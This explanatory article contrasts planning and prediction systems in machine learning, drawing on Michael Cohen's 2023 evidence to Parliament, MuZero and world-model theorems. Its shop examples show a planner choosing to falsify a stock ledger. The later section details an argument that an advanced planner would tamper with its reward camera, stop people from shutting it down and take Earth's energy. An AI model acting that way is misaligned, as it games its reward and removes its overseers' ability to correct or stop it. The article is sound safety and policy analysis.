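# Planning systems and prediction systems in machine learning: how they differ and what the difference means for risk

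## What are planning systems and prediction systems, and who separated them?

A prediction system estimates something, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, while a planning system chooses what to do, such as which power stations to run tomorrow. Both may use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by fitting data, and a grid operator may run them side by side. A forecast of 40 gigawatts at six in the evening is good if actual demand turns out to be close to that, whereas a choice of power stations is good if no other mix would have met demand at a lower cost.

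Some researchers argue that the most serious dangers of advanced AI come from systems that plan, and that laws and designs should treat those systems separately from systems that only predict. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering science at the University of Oxford, made this argument to British lawmakers in January 2023.

### The terms

A predictor is a system trained to match recorded examples, and its output estimates or samples what would come next in such data. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a program to improve its outputs. For the demand forecaster, engineers collect several years of records (temperature, day of the week and hourly demand) and have the program predict the demand for each past hour. They measure the difference between each prediction and the recorded demand, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeat the process many times. The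 objective is the quantity that training or search is meant to raise or lower, which in this case is the prediction error.

The same training method also applies to systems that don't look like forecasters. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the early GPT language models took all the words so far as input, with the next word as the recorded answer, and learned which words tend to follow. Some image generators work similarly. Engineers add noise to a picture step by step and train a program to predict the slightly cleaner version from the slightly noisier one. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and run the prediction repeatedly. A predictor samples when it draws one plausible continuation instead of reporting a single best estimate.

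A planner compares possible courses of action by their expected results and picks the one that scores best on a goal. The scheduler might compare keeping a coal station warm overnight with shutting it down and starting a gas station at dawn. It works out the fuel bill and the cost of a possible shortfall for each option, then picks the cheaper one. The scheduler also has an objective, the total cost, which it uses every time it runs. The forecaster used its objective only during training and produces tomorrow's estimate without it.

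To score an option, the scheduler needs a world model, the part of a system that works out what would follow from that option. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines this kind of model as one of how the world changes as a result of actions, including doing nothing. Engineers can sometimes write the model by hand. DeepMind could give AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, the rules of the game, so the program only had to find good moves. Nobody has such rules for the real world, as Cohen remarks in the interview, so a planner that acts there has to learn its world model from data. That learning is ordinary prediction, so such a planner contains a predictor.

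A system can also learn how to act from reward, a number that measures how well its actions turned out. Suppose the grid operator sends the scheduler a number every hour, high when power was cheap and the lights stayed on, and low after a blackout. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act so that it collects high reward over time. In Cohen's description, the program, which researchers call an agent, outputs actions and receives observations and rewards. It learns from its history how actions lead to later rewards, then selects actions to make those rewards as large as possible. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

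The last term is the horizon, which is how far ahead a system counts results when it chooses an action. A scheduler with a one-hour horizon might shut the coal station at midnight to save fuel and leave the grid short of power at seven, because it did not count results that far ahead. *Agent Design Space* puts agents on a scale that starts with non-planning agents, which do not consider the future at all, and "myopic" agents, which look one step ahead. Next are agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, then agents that look ahead until they reach some end point, and finally agents that plan on going on forever. The textbook's example is a dog, which will run to its owner for a reward but plausibly has no goals for a few months from now, whereas people work today for next year's holiday.

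A system has a horizon only if it makes choices for the sake of future outcomes. A system that forecasts electricity demand in 2050 has no horizon in this sense, even though its subject is a distant year, because it chooses nothing in order to affect what happens then.

### The evidence to the House of Commons

Engineers knew these terms well before 2023. Cohen's contribution was to propose the distinction between predictors and planners to a legislature as a basis for regulation.

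Cohen and Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was the opening session of the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that the difficulty of defining AI came up at once. Osborne described AI in terms of learning, adaptivity and some degree of autonomy, but he called such definitions rough and ready and doubted that anyone would arrive at a unifying one. He concluded that government should consider applications case by case.

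When committee member Tracey Crouch asked about risks, Cohen replied that AI better than people at nearly every task could kill everyone. He compared training such a system with training an animal. A dog given treats for doing what its owner wants will learn to do it, but it can help itself if it finds the treat cupboard. A bear trained the same way would probably take the bag of treats from its trainer by force. Cohen said that a system able to secure its own reward would use as much energy as it could to keep it, leaving none for people.

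The bear comparison condenses an argument that Cohen, Osborne and Marcus Hutter published in 2022. LawZero's short biography *Michael Cohen* describes the finding as "subject to several assumptions", a qualification the comparison leaves out.

Osborne had already told the committee about another dog, in Paris in 1908, which was given a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then started pushing children into the river. That dog exploited a badly chosen reward. Cohen's bear is a harder case, because better judgement about when to give treats would not have helped the trainer.

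Crouch took Cohen to mean that nobody could reduce the risk, and he disagreed. "AI can cover prediction and planning mainly," he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, and he did not expect this outcome from systems that only predict. He gave the example of a system trained to imitate a person, which would not take over the world any more than that person would. He also thought that very good imitations of people could produce much of what people now produce, far more cheaply. Lawmakers could therefore ban certain algorithms and still allow an enormous range of valuable AI.

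Crouch asked how anyone could design regulation for something without an agreed definition. "I think AI is the wrong concept," Cohen answered. Cohen said the risks came from a specific subclass of algorithms that regulation could target by name: long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world. "Long-term" specifies the planning horizon, "planning" excludes demand forecasters, and "learned model" excludes chess programs whose developers wrote down the rules.

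Cohen wanted regulators to examine the algorithm's design, since people may be unable to understand the inner workings of the model it produces. He doubted that testing would prevent catastrophe, because a system much smarter than people would presumably avoid showing warning signs while they could still switch it off. In 2024 he and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal in *Science* on "long-term planning agents". The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced the proposal in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

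Cohen's claim about prediction was limited to human extinction, and he offered it as an expectation, with one example to support it. A predictor can still do other kinds of harm without planning. Earlier in the same session, Cohen had agreed that biased data lead to biased predictions, and Osborne had cited an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured men over women with otherwise identical CVs.

The British government's white paper of March 2023 instead proposed to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". A UK parliamentary committee's interim report that summer, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), set out twelve challenges, from bias to existential risk, and defined none of them by whether a system plans. On the prospects for international agreement, it quoted Cohen as saying that there would be no space race for a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance"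 if everyone understood that the button would kill everyone.

Osborne endorsed everything Cohen said while also steering the committee towards applications. The two approaches can coexist, but a rule about use requires information about what a hospital or a police force does with its software, while a rule about design requires information about how the software makes its choices.

### Three distinctions that look similar

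Supervised learning trains a program on examples with recorded answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on reward. Predictors usually come from supervised learning and many planners from reinforcement learning, but the two distinctions don't match exactly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen grants that one could describe supervised learning as a very myopic case of reinforcement learning, in which the program earns a reward for each correct prediction and nothing otherwise. Under that description, the forecaster is still not a planner. A scheduler that searches through hand-written equations for the cheapest mix of stations is a planner, even though nobody trained it. *Agent Design Space* treats how far ahead an agent plans and whether its knowledge is given or learned as separate dimensions of its design.

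"Chatbot" and "agent" are names for products. A chatbot answers messages, while an agent, in current commercial usage, carries out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser. A product with either name may or may not plan. Textbooks use "agent" more loosely and count even a thermostat as one. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions. One dimension is planning and self-monitoring, and another is learning. They observe that people do not usually call digit recognisers or AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, agents, because such systems only predict and categorise.

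So far this agrees with Cohen's division, but the agreement weakens with newer systems, because the agents that Chai and Railton mainly discuss run on large language models, which are first trained to predict. Chatbots also mix prediction and planning. Cohen says in the interview that ChatGPT produces words that are plausible as human text and that also do well on a reward signal from its developers.

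"Narrow" and "general" describe how many subjects a system covers. A language model trained only to continue text is a very broad predictor, since people write about nearly everything. A chess program is a skilled planner that can only play chess. The UK Government's analysis of frontier AI traced a model's risks to its capabilities and the way people use it. Breadth still matters to Cohen's worry, because the system he described to the committee was smarter than people in every domain. A planner that models only a chessboard cannot include the treat cupboard in its plans. But covering more subjects does not by itself make a predictor start comparing courses of action.

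Cohen's division is contested for two main reasons. First, a system trained only to predict may come to plan as it improves, although Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the language models of the day did not construct and execute long-term plans. Second, real systems mix prediction and planning, as the grid operator's do once the scheduler uses the demand forecast, so a regulator may struggle to say which kind of system a finished product is.

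## How does each kind of system arrive at its output?

The grid operator's forecaster and scheduler do different jobs, so their outputs would differ even if they worked the same way. The two procedures are easier to compare on the same job. Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 mornings on which its manager restocked, ordering from supplier A 700 times and from supplier B 300 times. The manager never took a third available action, C, which is to order nothing and type a higher figure into the stock ledger.

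### The predictor

A predictor starts from a fixed data set of pairs. Each pair has an input x (whatever the shop knew that morning) and a recorded answer y (what the manager did). The model turns x into a probability for every possible answer, written p(y | x) and read as "the probability of y given x". Training lowers the log loss, a sum over all the recorded pairs:

log loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

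The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. The minus sign makes the loss positive, so it is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability and becomes very large as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose all the mornings looked alike, so the model only has to choose three probabilities. If it gives A and B 50% each, its loss over the 1,000 mornings is 693 (using natural logarithms). If it gives A 70% and B 30%, the loss falls to 611. This is the minimum, because log loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. A model that gave C 98% and A and B 1% each would have a loss of about 4,605. The calculation does not use the amount of stock that arrived.

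A large model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of three, and the training program calculates which direction of change in each one would lower the loss.

The manager never chose C in the recorded data, so a model that used the raw frequencies would give C zero probability and incur an infinite loss if the manager ever chose it. A common remedy is to add one to each action's count. The counts become 701, 301 and 1 out of 1,003, and the predictor gives A 69.9%, B 30.0% and C 0.1%. C's probability is low because C is absent from the record, not because it is dishonest. An honest third supplier the manager had never used would also get 0.1%.

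The shop can use these probabilities either to pick the most likely action, which is A every time, or to draw a sample, which will be A on about seven mornings in ten and C on about one in a thousand.

### The planner

A planner starts from a list of candidate actions and needs a world model and a score. Let the score be the stock figure in the ledger at noon. According to the world model, supplier A delivers a full load of 100 boxes on 80% of mornings and nothing on the others, while supplier B delivers 100 boxes on 90% of mornings. After C the ledger shows 100, because that is the number someone typed. The planner weights each possible result by its probability:

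expected score of action a = Σ p(result | a) × score(result)

The expected scores are 80 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C. The planner outputs the action with the highest score, so it picks C.

The planner doesn't penalize C for being absent from the records. The world model needs some basis for predicting 100, such as thousands of ordinary ledger entries in which the screen showed whatever a clerk had typed. But if the ledger software rejected manual entries, that prediction would be wrong, and the planner would still choose C and end up with a recorded stock of zero. A planner depends heavily on predictions about actions that nobody has tried, for which there is the least evidence.

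### What changes each output

The difference shows up most clearly when one ingredient changes at a time.

| Change | Predictor's output | Planner's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 69.9%, B 30.0%, C 0.1% | C |
| Score the boxes on the shelf, not the ledger figure | A 69.9%, B 30.0%, C 0.1% | B |
| Remove C from the options, keep the ledger score | A 70.0%, B 30.0% | B |
| Records show A 300 times and B 700 times | A 30.0%, B 69.9%, C 0.1% | C |

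If the score is the number of boxes on the shelf, C scores zero and the planner chooses B. The predictor's output stays the same because its procedure doesn't use the score. Under the original score, removing C shifts the predictor's output by a tenth of a percentage point but changes the planner's answer. Changing the manager's habits reverses which option the predictor gives the higher probability, but doesn't affect the planner's choice as long as the delivery estimates stay the same. In practice, a planner often learns those estimates from records too, so records can affect its choice, but only through what they imply about results.

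A shop that wants actions can still use the predictor, by carrying out whatever it predicts the manager would do. This is imitation learning. In its standard form, behaviour cloning, engineers choose the model's parameters to make the following sum as large as possible, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out:

Σ log π(a | h, g)

Here π is the policy, a is the action the demonstrator took, h is the history of observations and actions before it, and g is the task. The sum is the log loss with its sign reversed. After training, the system predicts an action, a robot or program carries it out, the new observation is added to the history, and the system predicts again. Several robot models, including RT-2 and OpenVLA, represent movements as sequences of tokens and learn them much as a language model learns text.

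A system that imitates the shop manager would average a recorded stock of about 83, compared with 90 for one that always orders from B. It copies both the manager's honesty and the manager's preference for the worse supplier. Zhu notes that behaviour cloning has no explicit mechanism for improving on the demonstrations. It also trains on situations the demonstrators encountered but runs in situations its own actions produce, so a small error can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. If the records come from several demonstrators, the system learns the mixture of their behaviour. For example, if one manager in twenty altered the ledger every morning, the imitator would alter it on about one morning in twenty.

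### Rewards that arrive later

Most decisions affect the ones that follow, so a planner usually has to score a sequence of results. The standard way is to add up the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, giving later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally. For values in between, the weights on the rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is a rough measure of the horizon, which is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99.

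Changing only the horizon can change what a planner does. Suppose that altering the ledger now requires a password, and that getting it takes a whole morning, during which the planner sends no order and the recorded stock is zero. From the next day on, the ledger can show 100 every morning. Always ordering from B is worth 90/(1 − γ), and getting the password first is worth 100γ/(1 − γ), which is larger once γ exceeds 0.9. At γ = 0.8, the values are 450 and 400, so the planner orders from B. At γ = 0.95, they are 1,800 and 1,900, so the planner gives up its whole first reward to get a password that is useful only later.

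Comparing sequences of actions takes a lot of computation because, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, N decisions with K options each produce Kᴺ possible sequences. A choice among three actions on each of 30 mornings already gives more than 200 trillion. Researchers picture the sequences as a tree that branches at every decision, and a practical planner examines only part of it. People do the same. In the experiments the paper reviews, participants dropped unpromising branches early and tended to look fewer steps ahead when a task became demanding.

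Engineers also limit the damage from bad forecasts by replanning at every step. In model predictive control, a long-established method, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and then plans again.

### MuZero: searching a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the classic example of a planner that learns its own world model. AlphaGo had beaten human players at Go in 2016, and two years later AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*). AlphaZero searched with a perfect simulator of the game, but MuZero had none and had to learn from play what its moves led to.

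MuZero learns three functions. A representation function turns the recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, a dynamics function predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising (the policy) and how much reward is still to come (the value).

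To choose a move, MuZero runs many short simulations in this learned model. Each one starts from the current hidden state and works down the tree. At every branching point it takes the action for which the following quantity is highest (slightly simplified here):

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried action a so far, P(a) is the probability the policy gave a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries for all actions at that point. The number c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours promising actions that the search has hardly examined.

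When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the dynamics function predicts what comes next and the prediction function estimates the value from there. MuZero then adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end and updates the average for each action on that path. For the password plan with γ at 0.95, a simulation two mornings deep would give 0 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.95² × 2,000 = 1,900, where 2,000 is the estimated value of all later mornings. This is the same as the figure for planning forever. A shallow search can therefore still have a long horizon, because the value estimate includes the rewards expected after the last step searched.

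MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then picked a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. In Atari the discount factor was 0.997, so a reward 231 decisions away, or about 15 seconds of play at four frames per decision, counted half as much as an immediate one. In board games, where the only reward is the final result, the discount factor was 1.

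All three functions learn by prediction. Training adjusts them so that the predicted reward matches the observed reward, the predicted value matches how the game went, and the policy matches the search's choices. The hidden state only has to support those predictions, so it need not resemble the board or the screen.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, matched it at chess and shogi, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. To see how much the search contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with a method that uses no search. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. More search during play helped a great deal in Go, but in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

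### Acting well without searching

MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation per move, which leaves the choice to the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

The policy learned to imitate the search's choices through training with cross-entropy, a form of the log loss. A predictor trained on a planner's decisions will reproduce them, including the bad ones. If the planner that alters the ledger had made the decisions on the 1,000 mornings in the shop's records, the predictor would give C a probability of 99.8%.

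A policy can also learn to favour good results without search at any stage. This is called model-free reinforcement learning because it builds no explicit world model. The system tries actions, receives rewards, and raises the probability of the actions that did better than average. A policy that starts with the manager's habits earns 83 on average. A earns 3 less than that, B earns 7 more and C earns 17 more. But the policy learns about an action only by trying it, and it tries C about one morning in a thousand. Early in training, the push towards B is therefore more than a hundred times as strong as the push towards C. If training goes on long enough and the policy keeps trying C occasionally, C eventually becomes its usual choice.

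A planner with a good world model picks C on the first morning. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the same trade-off in people, who seem to use both methods. Simulating consequences is slow but works in new situations, while relying on what worked before is quick but requires experience.

A trained model-free policy may map the morning's observations directly to "C" without comparing any actions. It would then not meet the definition of a planner, even though it produces the same output as the planner. The comparison happened during training, when reward favoured some actions over others.

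Whether a model-free policy compares options depends on its internal workings. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one careless push. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

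Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at each square of the grid, in which direction the network would later push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. Together, the predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one case the network first planned an obvious route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one. By changing the internal activity, the researchers could also make the network form and carry out a different plan. They studied one network in one small puzzle, so the result shows that reward alone can produce internal planning but not how often it does.

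### Is a loss just a negative reward?

Any loss becomes a reward when its sign is flipped. If a predictor's reward for each example is log p(y | x), lowering its log loss is the same as raising its total reward. On this view, the predictor is also maximising a score, and planning and prediction systems differ only in how we describe them. Cohen grants part of this, that supervised learning can be described as reinforcement learning that looks one step ahead.

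The equivalence holds because the data set is fixed. The manager's action on morning 12 and everything about morning 13 were in the records before the model produced anything. Since no output can change a later example, the total reward splits into a separate part for each example, and the best output for each example is also the best overall. The discount factor doesn't affect which outputs are best. In the password case, it determined which action was best, because what the planner did on the first morning changed the reward it could get on the second.

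In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen illustrates this with a dog. A real dog may walk into the room where its owner is because it can earn treats for tricks only there. He thinks one could in theory also train a myopic dog to do tricks. It would sit when told to, but it would have no reason to walk into the room first.

A system that looks only one step ahead can still be a planner. The shop's original planner looked no further than noon, and it picked C because its action changed the figure that determined its score. One-step reinforcement learning is the same as supervised learning when the score compares the output with an answer that the output cannot affect.

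Training can favour outputs for their effect on what is scored later, the feature that separates planning from prediction, even when each output is scored with a standard prediction formula. Suppose a manager reads a predictor's forecast every morning before ordering, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to maximise the forecasts' total accuracy over a year. The reward for each forecast is still log p(y | x), the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. But a forecast that nudges the manager into a fixed routine makes later mornings easier to predict, which raises the total reward, so training would favour it. An assessor therefore has to examine how the outputs affect later data as well as the loss function.

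### Why planners need prediction

The shop's planner had to predict deliveries to compare its options. A model-free policy learns which actions work without explicitly building a model of why they work. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must learn a world model, because an approximate one can be reconstructed from the agent's choices.

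The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe the current state, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action does not change over time, and that at least two actions are available.

The agent takes a goal as input and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

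Write P for the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only pose goals to the agent and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A more accurate model can be recovered from a more capable agent. If P is 0.8 and the failure rate is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and within 0.02 for one that can handle goals of depth 1,001.

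The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an investigator wants to find out how reliable supplier A is but can only watch the agent's choices. The investigator has the agent place ten orders with A and choose one of two goals, either that at most r orders arrive or that more than r arrive. The agent must commit to a goal with its first action, say by pressing a green button for "at most r" or a red one for "more than r".

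If A delivers 80% of the time, an optimal agent presses red when r is small. At r = 7 it still presses red, because the chance that more than seven orders arrive is 68%. At r = 8 it switches to green, because the chance that at most eight arrive is 62%. The investigator sees the switch at eight out of ten and concludes that the supplier's reliability is about 0.8. More orders give a more precise estimate. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise, and this is why δ appears in the formula.

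Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the competence assumption, but the probabilities the method recovered were still close to the true ones on average.

The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved separately that the choices of an optimal one-step agent do not usefully narrow down the probabilities. Such an agent can choose optimally by ranking B as more reliable than A, without estimating how reliable either one is.

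*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed some of the assumptions. It showed that the reconstruction still works, though less accurately, for randomised agents with a failure rate below one half, so these agents can't hide or avoid a world model by choosing at random. It also extended the reconstruction to environments that the agent sees only in part, and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

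The competence assumption is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They proved that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. The 2025 theorem still holds, because it concerns goals up to a fixed depth, but the new result suggests that real agents will be competent in some parts of their environment and not in others. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. Their test takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only where the investigator already knows that probability.

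An agent does not necessarily use the world model that an outsider can reconstruct from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the model exists, not that the agent plans with it, so a policy that meets their conditions could still work by habit. The proof also doesn't show that every system with a world model is an agent. A system can hold an accurate model of how suppliers behave and never order anything. The theorem doesn't address whether training for prediction alone could push such a system towards planning. Richens and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could extract the world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans before letting it act.

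## Why might a capable planner work against the people who run it?

The shop's planner altered the ledger because the ledger figure was its score. The shop could fix that by scoring the boxes on the shelf instead, but someone would still have to count the boxes and send the count to the planner. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a better choice of score can't remove the weakness in this last step. They argued that a capable enough planner would take control of whatever delivers its reward, and of anyone who might interfere.

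### The box and the camera

The argument begins with an imaginary box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining it sets aside the problem of a badly chosen reward. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and sends its reading to the planner as a reward. The planner has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

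After a while, the planner has a long record of actions and rewards, and at least two hypotheses explain it equally well. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera captures. Both fit because the two numbers have been identical as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen calls these hypotheses the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further from the planner than the camera is.

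If the box hypothesis is true, the planner can only score well by making the world better, but if the camera hypothesis is true, it can score well by any means that puts a 1 in front of the camera. The planner can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. Nothing the planner observes can refute the camera hypothesis in this way, because every reward it receives comes through the camera.

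Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely the planner thinks the camera hypothesis is and how far ahead it counts rewards. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%. It gets a reward of 0.6 a day by improving the world, and could get 1 a day by controlling what the camera sees if the hypothesis is true. To run the test, it gives up one day's reward. It then gains an expected 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004 for every later day, so it makes up the loss after 150 days. A planner that counts only its next five rewards would skip the test, while one that counts the next 30 years would expect to gain about 44 after giving up 0.6. If the planner gave the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, it would take about four million years to make up the loss.

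Once the planner has its answer from the test, it compares ways of keeping a 1 in front of the camera. Taping a card to the lens works until somebody notices and switches the computer off. If there is a one in a thousand chance each day that something ends the signal for good, the planner can expect about 1,000 days of full reward. Cutting the daily risk to one in ten thousand raises that to about 10,000 days, and further cuts raise it more.

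Cohen and Hutter explain this step for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little, so the planner would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. It needs no ill will to do this. People need some of that energy to grow food, and the planner's score includes no penalty for taking it.

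One of Cohen's interviewers thought that a system able to build a comet defence would find it easier to rewrite its own code so that its reward always read as maximal. Cohen replied that a planner that did only this would predict that people would notice and shut it down, so the plan that scores best includes stopping them. For the same reason, he expects a very capable planner to avoid small, visible tampering that would get it switched off.

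The other interviewer asked whether trainers could hold up sheets of paper during training and mark those rewards as false, say by pressing a button. The camera hypothesis still fits the training data with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thought that enough complications of this kind might lead a planner to dismiss the hypothesis from the start, and he wanted people to investigate this.

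He was less hopeful about using other advanced planners as guards. The most capable system could offer to secure the guards' rewards along with its own, and they would get the most reward by accepting.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues restrict the argument to an advanced agent that must learn its goal and plan in an environment it doesn't know in advance. Even for such an agent, the conclusion needs six assumptions.

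| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where reward comes from at least as well as a person would | The camera hypothesis may never come up |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of finding things out | It may consider both hypotheses and never test them |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis | It takes the box hypothesis for granted, so a test looks like a waste of reward |
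| 4. Testing costs little | The test uses up more reward than the answer is worth |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably take control of its reward | The agent would secure the signal if it could, but no available plan does so |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable one if winning is possible | People can still stop it |

Assumptions 1 to 4 are about which plan scores best, and assumptions 5 and 6 are about whether that plan succeeds. If the first four hold but 5 or 6 is false, the operators have a system that would take control if it had the means.

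Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis. The alternative, that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it registers a win, is much longer and doesn't help predict the moves. A planner that works with computers, cameras and people already has to model those things, so the camera hypothesis adds very little to its model. The assumption is therefore more plausible when the planner's work involves more of the real world, which is also where a general planner would be most valuable.

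Assumption 2 can also fail. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent that judges each course of action by the worst prediction among the models it still finds plausible, so it usually rates untried schemes poorly. He doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident. Avoiding assumption 5 would also take deliberate design. Cohen suggests sealing the system in a room with its operator and having it count only the rewards that arrive before the door opens.

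The argument includes no estimate of when such agents will exist. Cohen told his interviewers that agents this advanced could plausibly take another 80 years, although he did not think that particularly likely. He also doubted that a milder form of the argument applies to weaker systems, since people would switch off a weak planner that did anything that looked bad.

### Do trained systems seek reward at all?

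In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we should not expect capable agents trained with reward to become "reward optimizers". He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza. Reward changes the network during training, but that does not by itself determine what the trained network will pursue.

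One of Cohen's interviewers illustrated the objection with dog breeding. A breeder could pick the dog that performs a task best from a litter of ten, breed from it, and repeat this for many generations. The final dogs would be very good at the task, although no dog had ever learned that a selection process existed.

Cohen replied with an example about video games. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to learn what raises the score, and the rest to raise it. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen doesn't mind whether anyone calls this "wanting reward". In his terms, a program that "just wants to win at chess" has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from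 winning at chess.

He also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person, across many kinds of task, without trying to, though he grants that a system trained for a narrow task might.

Turner's claim is narrower than his essay's title. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods, a form of model-free reinforcement learning. MuZero is outside that group because it searches for moves with high predicted reward, and reward is the target by design for planners of that kind. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is so.

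It also matters whether the system still learns after release. The essay *Two notions of a goal* separates agents that stop learning at a training cut-off and then only choose actions from continual learners such as people, whose motives keep changing while they act. An agent that no longer sees any reward can't run the test with the sheet of paper. Cohen accepts this but expects such agents to be of limited use for some jobs. Even with fixed parameters, an assistant could still take a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence about what it should be doing, and could find ways to get that response without doing the work.

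Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's view. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people organise their lives around doing so. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only test people in circumstances that have occurred. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training program with a world model can simulate circumstances that have not yet occurred and correct a policy that handles them badly. He therefore expects better training methods to close the gap between what a system pursues and what its reward measures. His reply depends on how training methods develop, and it is weaker for systems trained without such simulations.

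### Power as a means to almost any goal

Cohen's argument requires a planner that learns its goal from a signal, but an older argument also covers planners with a fixed goal. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Money and continued operation are examples, since an agent with almost any aim can do more if it has money and can do little after someone switches it off. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. This could happen without any fault in the machine's reward signal.

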